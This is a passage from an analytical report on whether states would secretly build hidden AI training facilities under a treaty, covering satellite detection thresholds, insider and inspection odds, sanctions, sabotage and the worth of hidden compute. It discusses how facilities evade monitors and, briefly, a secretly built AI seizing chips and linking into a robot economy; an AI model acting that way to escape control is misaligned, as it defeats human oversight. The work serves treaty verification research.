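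Assuming that value falls in proportion is crude, because a model trained with half the computation may be much more than half as useful. If value fell only with the square root of relative position, the late facility would be worth $35 billion at the unrestricted rates and $330 billion at the restricted ones. If value fell in proportion but the owner could buy new chips and adopt the latest methods just before opening, only the growth in spending would reduce the facility's value, and it would be worth $41 billion and $471 billion respectively. In both cases, the delay stops the project at the unrestricted rates but not at the restricted ones.

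#### Starting late during a full pause

In Gan's model of a pause, a country that is six months behind when the pause begins and secretly resumes development on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits a year to resume, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7.

Starting two years late therefore delays the result by less than 18 months. This depends on Gan's assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If a treaty also stopped the growth in chips, the late starter would lose the full two years.

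### What would still make a cheater hurry

Machines still wear out when progress elsewhere slows. If 2% of a facility's servers failed each month, as at IBM, and nobody could repair them, continuing a run would gain less and less. Adding that loss to the formula, again as an illustration, cuts the longest useful run at the restricted rates from 29 months to about 23. It makes almost no difference at the unrestricted rates, because the run ends before many servers fail. Wear therefore limits a patient cheater only slightly, and even less where technicians can make repairs.

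Repairs require parts, which may be hard to get. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that if governments located and tracked a very large share of existing chips from the start, little would be left for a cheater to hide. A cheating state could then not buy more chips to make up for a late start or to replace broken ones. This is a stronger reply than wear alone, but it depends on chips being scarce. Rivals bound by the same treaty would not be advancing quickly either, so the chips the state already had would remain close to the best in use.

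Leaders may also be impatient. Suppose a leader values a benefit a quarter less for each year of delay. The late facility in the worked example, worth $218 billion at the restricted rates, would then be worth about $123 billion to that leader, just below the break-even value. But an impatient leader may also discount the punishment, since discovery could come years later and fall on a successor. If the leader discounted the $100 billion penalty at the same rate, the project would again be worthwhile. Governments have also persisted with slow secret projects. China spent well over a decade on the underground 816 nuclear plant and never finished it.

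A fixed end date for the agreement would do more to make delay a disadvantage again. In Gan's example, the leader resumes development after a 36-month pause. A country that began its secret programme at month 24 would catch up with the leader at about month 30, six months before the pause ended. One that began after month 32 would still be behind when the leader restarted.

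## How likely a hidden facility is to be found, and what would follow

The break-even rule takes p, the probability of discovery, as given, but p depends on how large the site is, how long the secret has to last and how much access a treaty gives monitors. Most of the published evidence concerns large sites that nobody was trying to hide, so it is more useful for judging whether monitors can recognise a facility than for estimating how likely they are to find a hidden one.

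### Finding a site from above

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a site that its owner has not tried to hide only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs tall arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. These are economical only above 5 to 10 MW and look odd beside a building of 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

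Smaller sites look more ordinary, as the table shows.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Undisguised site | Deliberately hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to conceal, but monitors cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Monitors cannot rule it out |
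| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Monitors cannot rule it out |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinguishing feature | Monitors cannot rule it out |

The last column reflects how little anyone has studied deliberate concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten attach large uncertainty to it. "Cannot rule it out" does not mean that a hidden site would probably escape detection.

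The 10 MW threshold rests on a single test. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that picks out data centres in satellite images, found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample held nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so on this evidence the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. With only four misses, the program's real success rate on such small sites could still be as high as one half, at the 95% confidence level. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the test shows only that detection at 10 MW is possible. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish.

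The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives much less reason to expect a search to succeed. It covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and finds that even these may look too generic for an analyst to identify without knowing where to look. It describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual", which is hard to reconcile with Clymer's result.

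Both could be right, because recognising data centres in a set of pictures is easier than searching a whole country for them. In a country-wide search, even a low rate of false alarms produces a long list of suspect buildings. For example, a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would give monitors 1,000 false leads in a country with a million large buildings.

Once analysts know where a site is, they can learn a good deal about it from images. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. An image from 18 days earlier shows builders still laying the foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permits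 for 15.

Estimates of capacity are rougher. Analysts who counted the cooling equipment at Colossus estimated 200 to 500 MW for a site expected to have 300 MW. Epoch AI claims narrower margins for its full method.

The best public example at the scale of the earlier $7 billion illustration is a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 MW and $6.4 billion. In August 2026, analysts judged that one of its buildings was running, without needing an inspector to visit. They relied partly on coloured smears in the image left by the cooling tower fans, which Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes as a sign of movement. But Huawei was not hiding the site, and the estimate relies partly on the company's own disclosures.

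Public researchers have also become much better at finding AI facilities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset captured 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputers. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Epoch's tracking covered about 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. The first figure is a share of machines and the second a share of computing power, so they are not strictly comparable, but coverage seems to have improved.

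The remaining 56% is mostly computing that researchers have not yet catalogued, so it is weak evidence of how much anyone could hide. The catalogue is also weighted towards large sites. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* average about 200 MW, twice the size of the facility in the illustration. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power, and that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases. A government hiding a site would try to keep it out of those sources.

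### Construction and repairs

Satellites are best at showing change. Builders alter a wide area over many months as they clear land, pour foundations and put up steel, and until the roof goes on, an image may even show how they plan to arrange the racks. A finished building changes very little, so the Federation of American Scientists recommends imagery for following construction but thinks it poorly suited to watching a site that is already running.

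Teague and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about seabed facilities. They expect heat from a running facility to be detectable from space only in shallow or calm water. They calculate that a 150 MW facility might warm the surface of still water by about 0.7 degrees Celsius, or 2.4 degrees in summer. In open coastal water, natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees would probably hide the change.

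Sound is a slightly more promising way to find the facility. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a sensor within about 5 to 20 kilometres could probably detect them. But ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations make the same tone, so monitors would still need something like an underwater drone with sonar to confirm the source.

Construction at sea would be far more conspicuous, because monitors can use satellites to watch the few suitable shipyards and cable-laying ships. Repairs would bring vessels back to the site throughout the facility's life. Teague and colleagues therefore think monitors are much more likely to detect an underwater facility during construction or maintenance than during normal operation.

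They add that monitors could miss a cable laid before a treaty came into force. The same problem arises on land, but satellite companies keep their old images, which partly solves it. Once someone suspects a building, an analyst can use those images to see how it went up. The Ajman timeline came from archived images.

### People, paperwork and inspectors

The people who build and run a facility know things about it that images can't show. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five would protect whistleblowers and four would use human intelligence or interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these methods to be less effective at smaller sites too, because fewer people work there.

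The more insiders a project has, the more likely it is that one will inform on it. If each insider has a one-in-5,000 chance of informing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so that year is 18% with 1,000 insiders and 2% with 100. The one-in-5,000 figure is a guess, and the true odds would depend heavily on the country.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that this difference between countries would make a treaty lopsided. It says Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that the law would more or less hold the United States to the rules while the Communist Party made sure that nobody in China obeyed them. The claim about Beijing's intentions is speculative. It is more plausible that an insider in China would run greater risks and have fewer people to tell, which would lower p there unless foreign agencies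 compensated for it.

Foreign intelligence services may have to rely on recruiting agents to find a hidden facility. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood governments with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate. It is unclear whether these changes would, on balance, make a hidden facility easier or harder to find.

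Governments also reveal their activities in their own paperwork. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's armed forces published over three years, and reports that those forces were acquiring advanced American chips. A state would presumably be more careful with a project that broke a treaty, but a large organisation buys from many suppliers, and not all of its purchasing staff know what is secret.

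A state can use satellites, spies and public records to monitor another state's AI computing without its consent. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop such methods. The agencies could start before any treaty exists and continue if one collapsed.

Inspectors need a state's consent to visit a suspected site, but a visit can establish whether it is a hidden facility. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include challenge inspections, in which one side can demand to see a site that the other has not declared. For underground sites, inspectors could also use seismic sensors to detect compressors and fans. The sensors have to be close to the site, so inspectors could use them to check a suspected location but not to search a whole country.

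Inspectors' chances of finding a hidden site depend on how good their leads are. Suppose the site is one of 1,000 industrial buildings with a plausible power supply, and inspectors can visit 50 a year. If they choose at random, they have a 5% chance of finding it in the first year. If satellite images and an informant's report narrow the list to 100, the chance rises to 50%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect electricity records and satellite images together to narrow such a list more than either would alone, because a building that looks normal may still draw an unusual amount of power.

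### How time raises the risk

Each extra year gives monitors another chance. Suppose they find the site at a constant rate of h a year, for as long as it stays secret. The chance that it is still secret after T years is then e^(−hT), which makes the probability of discovery

p = 1 − e^(−hT).

At h = 0.3, the chance of discovery is 45% over two years and 70% over four. If, as in the earlier example, hiding doubles the cost of the facility to $14 billion and discovery costs the state $100 billion, the break-even value is about $107 billion for a two-year project and $280 billion for a four-year one. The table repeats the calculation at other rates, using whole percentages for p. The rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured h for a hidden AI facility.

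| Yearly rate h | p after two years | Break-even value | p after four years | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | $39 billion | 33% | $70 billion |
| 0.3 | 45% | $107 billion | 70% | $280 billion |
| 0.6 | 70% | $280 billion | 91% | about $1,200 billion |

Independent methods add to the rate. If satellites, informants and inspectors each had a rate of 0.1, together they would reach 0.3.

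Under a treaty, patience benefits a cheater less than the earlier finding suggested, because a slower project has to stay secret for longer. At the restricted rates of progress, a state could reach 10^27 FLOP in 2.4 years with about 27,000 H100-equivalents, or in 4.5 months with about 170,000. If construction took 18 months in either case, the slower project would have to stay secret for 3.9 years and the faster one for 1.9. At h = 0.3, monitors would have a 69% chance of discovering the slower project and a 43% chance of discovering the faster one. A smaller site should be harder to find, but its yearly discovery rate would have to be less than half as high for the slower project to be the safer choice.

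Under a strict limit, monitors have much less time to find a hidden facility. A thousand H100-equivalents can pass 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in 23 days. If setting up the site took six months, the whole project would take less than seven months, and even at h = 0.3 the chance of discovery would be only 16%. For a 1 MW site, h would probably be lower than that. A state that wanted to go far beyond the ceiling would have to keep the site running, and the risk of discovery would keep growing.

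A constant rate is a simplification. If construction is the most visible stage, the rate should be higher then. If it is 0.5 a year during 18 months of construction and 0.1 a year during two years of operation, the overall probability of discovery is 61%. If the owner finished the site before anyone was looking, only the two years of operation count, and the probability falls to 18%. This is a strong reason for monitors to start watching before a treaty takes effect.

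More time also doesn't help if monitors lack a method that works. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.6 or zero, where zero means the monitors have no way to detect this kind of site. The probability of discovery is then 35% after two years and only 45% after four. If a project has survived for several years, h is probably zero, and the project's owner will feel safer as time passes.

### What other governments could do

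L, the loss from discovery, depends mainly on what other governments do once they know, which a state thinking of cheating has to guess.

Sanctions could cost a large trading economy $100 billion, the penalty in the worked example. For a country that produces $20 trillion a year, sanctions would have to cut output by a quarter of 1% for two years to cause that loss. For a country that produces $500 billion a year, the same loss would be a fifth of its annual output, and few sanctions do that much damage.

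Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so governments would want good evidence first. An estimate from AI Futures Project depends on the strength of evidence, because it concerns how much computing power China could divert before a deal without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. Washington might strongly suspect a violation well before it had such evidence. Suspicion may be enough for a government deciding whether to restart its own programme, but it is unlikely to persuade a dozen trading partners to give up business.

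The agreement might also collapse, which would hurt the violator because its rivals would resume training with far more chips. The hidden facility in the earlier example, two years late, was worth $218 billion when a treaty slowed progress but only $2.4 billion when progress was unrestricted. A cheater therefore needs the treaty to survive. The states that obey the treaty need this too, and they might prefer to overlook a small breach if the alternative were a race. A violator that expects this will assume it faces only a quiet protest.

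### Sabotage and its critics

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage a state's attempt to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals cannot safely wait to see how such a project turns out, because the state could come to dominate them or could lose control of the superintelligence and endanger everyone. The paper holds that the leading AI powers already face the threat of sabotage from one another.

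Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether governments could see enough of each other's progress for deterrence to work. Data centres and chips are imperfect signs of how advanced a project is, since better training methods can produce sudden gains that outsiders don't notice. Governments could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. The problem is worse for hidden facilities, because rivals also have to find them.

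However, a rival could sometimes sabotage a facility without knowing where it is. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing supply-chain components would risk bringing Chinese "trojan horses" into American data centres. A hidden facility that used foreign parts would face the same danger from the countries that made them, even if nobody had found it.

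RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object to the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage threatens a country that has attacked nobody, and carrying out that threat could start a war. To reduce that danger, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states start with spying and covert cyberattacks and turn to physical strikes only if those fail. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Neither measure helps much with a hidden facility, because its owner has no reason to choose a site that suits its rivals.

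In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer their critics. As the title suggests, their defence is partly comparative, since an imperfect threat may still be better than a race with no restraint. That is a reasonable argument for having the threat, but it does not establish how large a penalty a state should expect for cheating, which is what L requires.

Sabotage may also only delay a project, and the damage then depends on how fast rivals are moving. If the facility's value is proportional to its position against rivals, as assumed earlier, a one-year delay would destroy about 93% of that value if rivals advance at the unrestricted rates, but only about a third at the restricted rates. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter a racing state more than a state cheating on a working treaty, unless rivals can strike repeatedly or destroy chips that the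 owner cannot replace.

Secrecy might make a hidden site easier to attack. In 2023 Denmark, Germany and Sweden told the UN Security Council that deliberate explosions had damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic. Teague and colleagues take the case as evidence that states can strike large undersea structures and that responsibility is hard to establish afterwards. The owner of a hidden facility would also find it awkward to complain, since it would first have to admit that the facility existed.

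### Monitoring that reveals too much

If detection is uncertain and punishment doubtful, the obvious remedy is closer monitoring. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) explains why governments so often refuse it. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can show an enemy where a country is weak. Arms control is possible only if some level of monitoring can verify compliance without revealing too much about these weaknesses. Often no such level exists, and both sides keep arming even though a deal would have saved them money. The paper finds this pattern in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War.

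The conflict is particularly sharp for AI if the penalty for cheating is sabotage. A complete list of where a country keeps its chips would make it much easier to find an undeclared cluster, but it would also be a list of targets. A government that took Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang seriously might refuse to hand over the list, even if it had nothing to hide.

Underwater monitoring has a similar drawback. Teague and colleagues suggest that treaty partners could host small underwater microphones and drones where someone might build an undersea data centre. They note that the agreement would have to expressly authorise such intrusive methods. Microphones near a coast could also pick up naval movements, so a country that keeps nuclear missiles on submarines would have good reason to refuse them. Other states could easily mistake that refusal for a sign of guilt.

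Negotiators faced this problem in 1963, when the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections were needed to police a complete ban on nuclear tests. According to War on the Rocks, each side based its number on a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, rather than on seismic data. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive verification. An AI treaty might likewise limit only the large sites that satellites can see.

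Monitors can avoid part of the conflict by collecting less information. War on the Rocks describes computing hardware that could cryptographically attest to how it had been used, so an inspector would not have to read the owner's files. This would help only at declared sites.

### Threatening a nuclear power

Deterrence depends on the penalty the violator expects, which may be far smaller than the one its rivals announce. Suppose a military strike would cost the violator $1 trillion, but its leaders see only a one-in-20 chance that anyone would carry one out. The threat of a strike then adds $50 billion to L. Sanctions that would cost $150 billion, and that the leaders think two-thirds likely, add $100 billion. In this illustration, the threat of sanctions deters twice as much because the leaders think sanctions are much more likely than a strike.

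Nuclear weapons are the main reason for this disbelief. A government that bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would risk its own cities to stop a project with uncertain results, on evidence that might be wrong. It could instead launch a cyberattack or cut off chip supplies, which carry less risk of escalation, or restart its own training, which carries even less. Against a nuclear power, L probably consists mostly of economic losses, covert sabotage and the end of the treaty. A state without nuclear weapons has more reason to fear an open attack.

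A threat to strike would be more believable if rivals were convinced that a hidden facility was about to produce superintelligence, since doing nothing might then look as dangerous as war. But a violator that believed this too would place enormous value on finishing.

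## What the hidden computing power would be worth

The value of a completed hidden facility depends on what it can produce and on what everyone else has by then. The same facility could fall steadily behind if others are racing openly, or eventually put its owner alone at the frontier if a strict treaty limits everyone else.

### What 100,000 chips could train

The facility in the earlier examples holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, each able to perform 990 trillion operations a second. Large training runs get about 40% of that speed in practice, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3, and a year has 31.6 million seconds. The facility could therefore perform

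100,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 31.6 million = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

That exceeds the limits in all four proposed training bans. It is also 2.5 times the computation xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That estimate seems to be the largest published for a 2025 model.

The largest training runs have probably grown since. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* starts from a projection that training runs will grow fourfold each year until the end of the decade. The table applies that rate from Grok 4's release in July 2025 and compares the results with the treaty limits. The figures for runs without a limit are illustrative extrapolations.

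| Outside the facility | Largest training run | The facility's yearly output by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, December 2026 | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP | About a third |
| No limit, December 2028 | 5.7 × 10^28 FLOP | About 2% |
| Ban above 10^27 | 10^27 FLOP | 1.25 times |
| Ban above 10^25 | 10^25 FLOP | 125 times |
| Ban above 10^24 | 10^24 FLOP | 1,250 times |

The 100,000 hidden chips look powerful only under the strict limits. If open development continues, the facility starts behind and falls further behind every year. Under a looser treaty, with a ban at 10^27, a year of secret work barely exceeds what everyone else may do legally.

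Even there, the table overstates what a state would gain by cheating, because models that companies trained before the ban on new training would still exist. If the best of those took 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the hidden facility would need almost three years to repeat the run from scratch, or 17 months if training methods had become twice as efficient. Until then, its owner would have nothing better than the old models, which others could still use. After that, its lead would keep growing, because the treaty would stop everyone else from training better models. An owner who started from an existing model would get ahead sooner.

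The value a government places on such a lead depends largely on what it believes the lead would bring. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a view among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". A government that believed this would value the lead at far more than the $500 billion in the earlier example, while one that expected rivals to copy its model within a year would value it much lower.

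### AI Futures Project's estimates

AI Futures Project has gone furthest in estimating what a hidden project could achieve. In a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, it combines a model of AI progress with a model of secret sites to estimate how many chips China could divert before an agreement took effect, and how much AI progress those chips would then allow.

The supplement assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China, also competently, starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could then hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal began (an 80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario supposes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so China's share would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

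The median estimate was 1.5 million when the plan came out, before any allowance for later detection. This is three times the 500,000 in the scenario branch about a covert Chinese project, so that branch is not the worst case. The writers also expect about half of the world's 200 million to go to AI research. If the hidden project used all 500,000 for research, it would have about 0.5% of the world's research computing, twice its share of the total.

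These figures depend on governments being able to trace nearly all existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the traceable share at 98.5%. Most chips sit in enormous data centres, and inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. Scott Alexander wrote the article and some of the plan's text, so the article does not independently confirm the estimate.

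Recent smuggling suggests that hundreds of thousands of chips can move without the authorities stopping them. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that China had received 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. But those smugglers were evading one country's export law, and under Plan A both governments would count chips together.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the untraced 1.5% of chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better systems ever faster. In a reply to a sceptic in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the plan's team said the hidden project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading developers had before the deal. The team member gave it about a 10% chance of reaching AI that outperforms top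 human experts before 2040 without being discovered.

The hidden project would have a thirtieth of the computing power that leading developers had before the deal. This is a smaller handicap than its quarter of 1% of the world's AI chips suggests, because that percentage compares the project with all owners of AI chips combined.

The 10% is the chance that the project both succeeds technically and stays secret. At those odds, success would have to be worth more than ten times the cost of the project, including the expected penalty. The same reply gives a chance of about 50% that the agreement would dissolve or weaken badly before 2040. By these estimates, that is five times as likely as a successful secret project, so a government deciding whether to hide chips might think more about what they would be worth after the agreement collapsed.

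The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty about their numbers as substantial. One of them expects to be very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, thanks to lie detectors and ways of checking AI computing without exposing private data. Without those inventions, this author still thinks discovery is very likely, but is less sure. Reliable lie detectors do not exist yet, so a state deciding today whether to hide a facility could reasonably rate its chances of avoiding discovery higher.

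The scenario's agreement begins about a year before AI can fully automate programming. The same author finds covert projects much more worrying if the agreement begins later, because they would then start with AI systems that could do much of the research.

### How fast a small project could improve its methods

If the hidden project has a thirtieth of the leading developers' former computing power and can close the gap only through better methods, the time it needs depends on how much more efficient those methods become each year. The table gives that time for several illustrative rates.

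| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to make up a thirtyfold gap |
|---|---|
| 1.26 times (tenfold in a decade) | 15 years |
| 1.4 times (the restricted rate used earlier) | 10 years |
| 1.58 times (a hundredfold in a decade) | 7 years |
| 1.73 times (half the recent pace) | 6 years |
| 3 times (the recent pace) | 3 years |

The estimate of more than a decade fits the slowest rates. If a hidden project could keep up the recent pace, it would catch up in about three years, perhaps before inspectors found it. Most of the disagreement over the value of hidden chips is about which rate is right.

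#### Why a small project might fail

A hidden project might lack the computing power to discover most improvements itself, and some of those made elsewhere would be hard to copy, such as a huge library of training exercises or software that a company has tuned to its own hardware. A new model design is easier to copy because a short paper can describe it. Plan A recommends that regulators steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy.

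One reader objected that a breakthrough might make the thirtyfold gap irrelevant. A human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second by one estimate, close to the speed of an H100. If someone found a method as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million artificial minds, or about 15,000 at a hundred times human speed.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that such leaps rarely happen at computing levels far below the frontier. People have long thought about brain-like designs without making them work. Their failure is fair evidence about human researchers, but weaker evidence about a project helped by thousands of capable AI systems. The paper grants that advances in neuroscience might make the problem easier.

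A hidden project might also struggle to get help from AI systems. According to the team's reply, monitors under Plan A would watch how people used the most capable legal systems, so the project could not easily use them for forbidden research. It would have to run copies on its own chips, leaving fewer for training and experiments.

The chips would also wear out. A reader who replied to AI Futures Project's announcement believed most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a ten-year project would have to replace all its chips at least once, with chips from factories that both governments were watching.

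The same reader doubted that a better model would be enough. If a superintelligence could build an invincible army in a basement, its owner would win at once. If it first had to build robots, factories and more chips, other countries would see the construction, and the reader expected them to bomb it. This argument is strongest in a world that has dismantled its chip industry, where any large build-up would stand out.

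Plan A is more vulnerable here because it would create so many computers and robots. The reader suggested that a secretly built AI could help its owner take a few percent of the declared chips out of rivals' reach and connect itself to an existing robot economy. Having more declared computing power makes the hidden share smaller, but it also gives a hidden project more to seize.

#### Why it might succeed

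A project that obtained other people's methods could skip much of the research. A comment in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives 4 × 10^28 FLOP as the computation that the fictional company in *AI 2027* used to create its superintelligence. At 40% of their rated speed, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do that much computation in about two years, and 500,000 could do it in about six and a half. The figure comes from a story, but if the true one were similar, the project would spend most of the estimated decade learning what to train, and stolen or published methods would shorten that time.

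Plan A requires open research so that no company can conceal a dangerous discovery. It accepts that a hidden project would therefore learn of any new approach immediately. According to a comment on AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors has since agreed that slowing progress has to depend mainly on regulation rather than openness.

Regulation probably cannot do that. Another commenter imagined regulators trying to judge whether a company's harmless-looking improvement had also made its models more capable, while politicians argued about something else, and did not expect such a system to slow progress by more than half. At half the recent pace, a hidden project that kept up with published methods would close a thirtyfold gap in about six years.

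A very long freeze could be dangerous even if methods improved slowly. A writer at AI Futures Project described a scenario set in 2040, in which the world dismantled its chip industry a decade earlier and is still negotiating how to restart it. Over that decade, a hidden project with 100,000 chips has made its methods ten to a hundred times as efficient. That requires gains of only 26% to 58% a year, compared with the recent improvement of threefold a year. The project is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few more.

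A late freeze would still leave the hidden project with a lot of catching up to do. If companies had reached 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, as Epoch AI projects, 100,000 chips using those improved methods would need 2.4 to 24 years to match the result. An earlier freeze would leave the project less to catch up with, but also weaker AI systems to help it.

Nobody has measured how fast a small, isolated group can improve training methods with AI help, though the speed probably depends on how much it can copy from others. On the evidence so far, a state with 100,000 hidden chips looks unlikely to win a quick race against much larger open projects. The chips look more useful under a freeze that lasts ten years or more, provided the state can keep replacing them.

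#### Whether governments would want the result

Fear of AI could reduce the value further. The reader who expected rivals to bomb a hidden project thought neither Washington nor Beijing would start one, because governments willing to dismantle their chip industries would be afraid of what AI could do. Another reader replied that each government would still gain power from an AI somewhat stronger than the agreement allowed. Governments that thought AI was more dangerous would set a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it.

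The reply is persuasive for a limit with a wide safety margin, such as the MIRI draft's. A government could train well past 10^24 FLOP and expect to avoid disaster, since many existing models have passed that level without causing one. The reply is less persuasive for a project aimed at superintelligence, because the same system would bring both the benefit and the danger. The first reader answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when cheating would benefit them, which is true but hard to rely on.

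### Cheaper ways to get the same thing

The hidden facility is worth only what it would provide beyond the state's best alternative. If its results were worth $500 billion and a stolen model would provide 80% of that, the facility would add $100 billion, which is less than the break-even value of $128 billion in the first worked example.

#### Stealing or copying a model

A thief who copies a trained model's parameters gets the model without paying to train it. The Harrises' April 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, warns that attackers could do this at leading American data centres. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the warning extends to the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project. The public version of the report is redacted, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence.

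Theft would be harder in the data centres that Plan A proposes. Their external network connections would be so slow that copying out a model's parameters would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten, and guards would search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices.

A developer can also imitate a rival's model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that Chinese companies were using distillation to make near-frontier models without costly innovation. He cited a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to do this. OpenAI has a commercial interest in making the accusation, but distillation is well known and needs far less computing power than original research.

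#### Using open models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. At the unrestricted rates of progress used earlier, a four-month lead corresponds to about 2.4 times the effective training budget. A government content to be that far behind could use open-weight models and would not need a hidden training facility.

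China is itself a leading source of open models. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release systems that are strong in areas such as coding and reasoning. Open models are therefore a better substitute for hidden computing power in a third country than in China, which would have to rely on other countries' releases to get anything new.

In an open race, stolen, distilled and open models are cheap substitutes for training one, which gives a state a good reason not to build a hidden facility. Under a freeze they are much less useful as substitutes, because they can only bring a state up to the best model that already exists. They would also make a hidden facility more productive, since it could start from one of them and spend its chips on improving it.

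#### Leaving the agreement openly

A government that wants more computing power than a treaty allows can also withdraw from the treaty. It then spends nothing on disguise and can use every chip it owns. Epoch AI calculated that a unified American project could reach 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, while spending a smaller share of national income than the country spent on NASA during the Apollo programme. The hidden facility would need 240 years to perform that much computation. Few other countries could match that effort, but any large AI power would have far more chips in its known facilities than in hidden ones.

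The gap would be wider under Plan A, which keeps adding computers while holding back methods. Forethought says total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the first increase started from 200 million H100-equivalents, a state with a tenth of the total would have 2 billion in 2033, or 4,000 times as many as a hidden cluster of 500,000.

Forethought warns that if the deal broke down, the build-up would make an intelligence explosion run about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. A commenter objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are available. Even if the speed-up were much smaller, a state in a hurry would gain far more from its declared chips than from its hidden ones.

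The great disadvantage of leaving the agreement is that rivals can restart training the same day. A hidden facility lets its owner train while the others don't. Plan A also puts each side's newest computers where the other could disable them, so a state that withdrew might lose the machines it was counting on. Both features make a hidden facility more attractive relative to withdrawal.

Governments sometimes leave arms agreements openly. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that the American and Russian limits on strategic weapons held for decades before Russia suspended them in 2023 and they expired in 2026.

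#### Staying in

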